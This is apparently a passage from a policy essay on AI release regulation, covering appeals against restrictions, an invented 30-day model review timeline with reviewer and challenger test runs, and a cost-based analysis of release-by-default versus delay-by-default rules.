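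An appeal should not suspend a restriction automatically, or every developer would appeal. Under the FISA system, by contrast, the activity under review could continue during the appeal. For AI, a short deadline protects the developer better than a suspension would. If the panel has not ruled within a week, the restriction could lapse unless the panel extends it.

A restriction should expire soon, so that officials have to keep justifying it, while an approval could last a year and end sooner if the model or its safeguards change significantly. A developer should not be able to renew an approval early to avoid a coming change in the law, as the government in effect did with its March certification for Section 702.

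### A 30-day review, day by day

In the following invented example, Congress has given an AI body these powers, and a developer wants to release a new model after a 30-day review. The developer reports that the model failed all 20 of its two-hour runs on the five-machine network.

| Day | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewers and the challenger get working access, and the developer signs for its log | The body's clerk confirms that the file is complete |
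| 2–4 | Reviewers read the transcripts and write down their own estimate before opening the developer's conclusion | Reviewers |
| 5–12 | Reviewers see three successes in 20 two-hour runs. On a fresh copy of the network, the challenger sees eight in 20 six-hour runs | Each team chooses its own tests |
| 13 | The draft finding goes to the developer and the challenger | Lead reviewer |
| 14–20 | The developer's engineers prove that one of the reviewers' successes came from a password in a readable file | Reviewers drop that run |
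| 21 | The finding becomes final: two successes in 19 short runs and eight in 20 long ones | Reviewers. The developer may attach a reply but cannot change the finding |
| 22–23 | An official restricts the model to vetted customers for 60 days while the developer improves its filters | The official, from the closed list |
| 24 | The developer appeals, asking for an unrestricted release | Developer |
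| 25–29 | A panel of two engineers and a retired judge hears both sides. It keeps the restriction but shortens it to 30 days | The panel |
| 30 | The body publishes the decision and a summary of the finding, and sends the full record to Congress | The clerk, by a fixed rule |

The developer and the reviewers disagree less than it first appears. If both teams had run the same two-hour test equally well, one team would get both successes and the other none about half the time. So the developer's clean score isn't evidence of dishonesty, and nobody needs to decide whose 20 runs were better.

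Their main disagreement is about the six-hour runs. The developer argues that a company would notice an intruder within two hours. The reviewers reply that many small companies have nobody watching the network at night. The reviewers decide what the evidence supports and report both time limits. The official then makes the political judgement of whether a model that succeeds in eight of 20 long runs is too risky for general release. The panel considers only whether the decision follows from the finding and whether a milder outcome would do. It shortens the restriction because the developer shows that it can repair the filter in a month.

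Under the 2026 executive order, the same review would have no formal effect after day 21. Officials could show the developer their finding and ask it to wait. If the developer refused, it could release the model on day 31, and officials would have to allow the release or look for some other law to use, as they did in June.

### When time runs out

Unlike the invented review, a real one may not finish on time. The reviewers' network might crash for a week, or the official might leave the file unread. The law has to specify whether the developer may release the model anyway.

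One way to choose between release by default and delay by default is to compare their expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the loss from delaying a safe one. Release by default has an expected loss of *pH*, and delay by default has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*, so delay is better when *p* is greater than *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*). That threshold is about 2 per cent if the harm would be 50 times the loss from delay, and 20 per cent if it would be four times the loss.

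Nobody can measure *H* precisely, but it depends heavily on whether the developer can withdraw the model. Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline on the day it received the directive because the model ran on computers it controlled. A model that anyone can download stays in circulation permanently. Delay by default is therefore much easier to justify for downloadable models, which the American framework reportedly excludes.

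The default also changes how people behave before the deadline. If the model goes on sale automatically on day 31, a developer gains by answering questions slowly and sending a large file on day 28. If the model stays off the market by default, an official can block it by doing nothing, without giving a written reason that anyone could challenge. The official also has a personal motive to wait, since the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely notice a useful product that arrived late.

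A mixed rule would reduce both problems. The clock would stop whenever the developer owed the body material, so the developer could not gain by delaying. On day 30, a hosted model with no finding of danger against it could be released generally. A hosted model with such a finding, or any downloadable model without a completed review, would wait up to 14 more days. If officials still had not decided by then, the hosted model could be released only to vetted customers. The downloadable model could not be released without a decision, but the developer could ask a court to order officials to decide within a week.

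The 14-day extension should require a named official's signature and immediate notice to Congress. A committee that received five notices in a year could ask whether the body was short of staff, developers were submitting poor files, or one official was delaying decisions.
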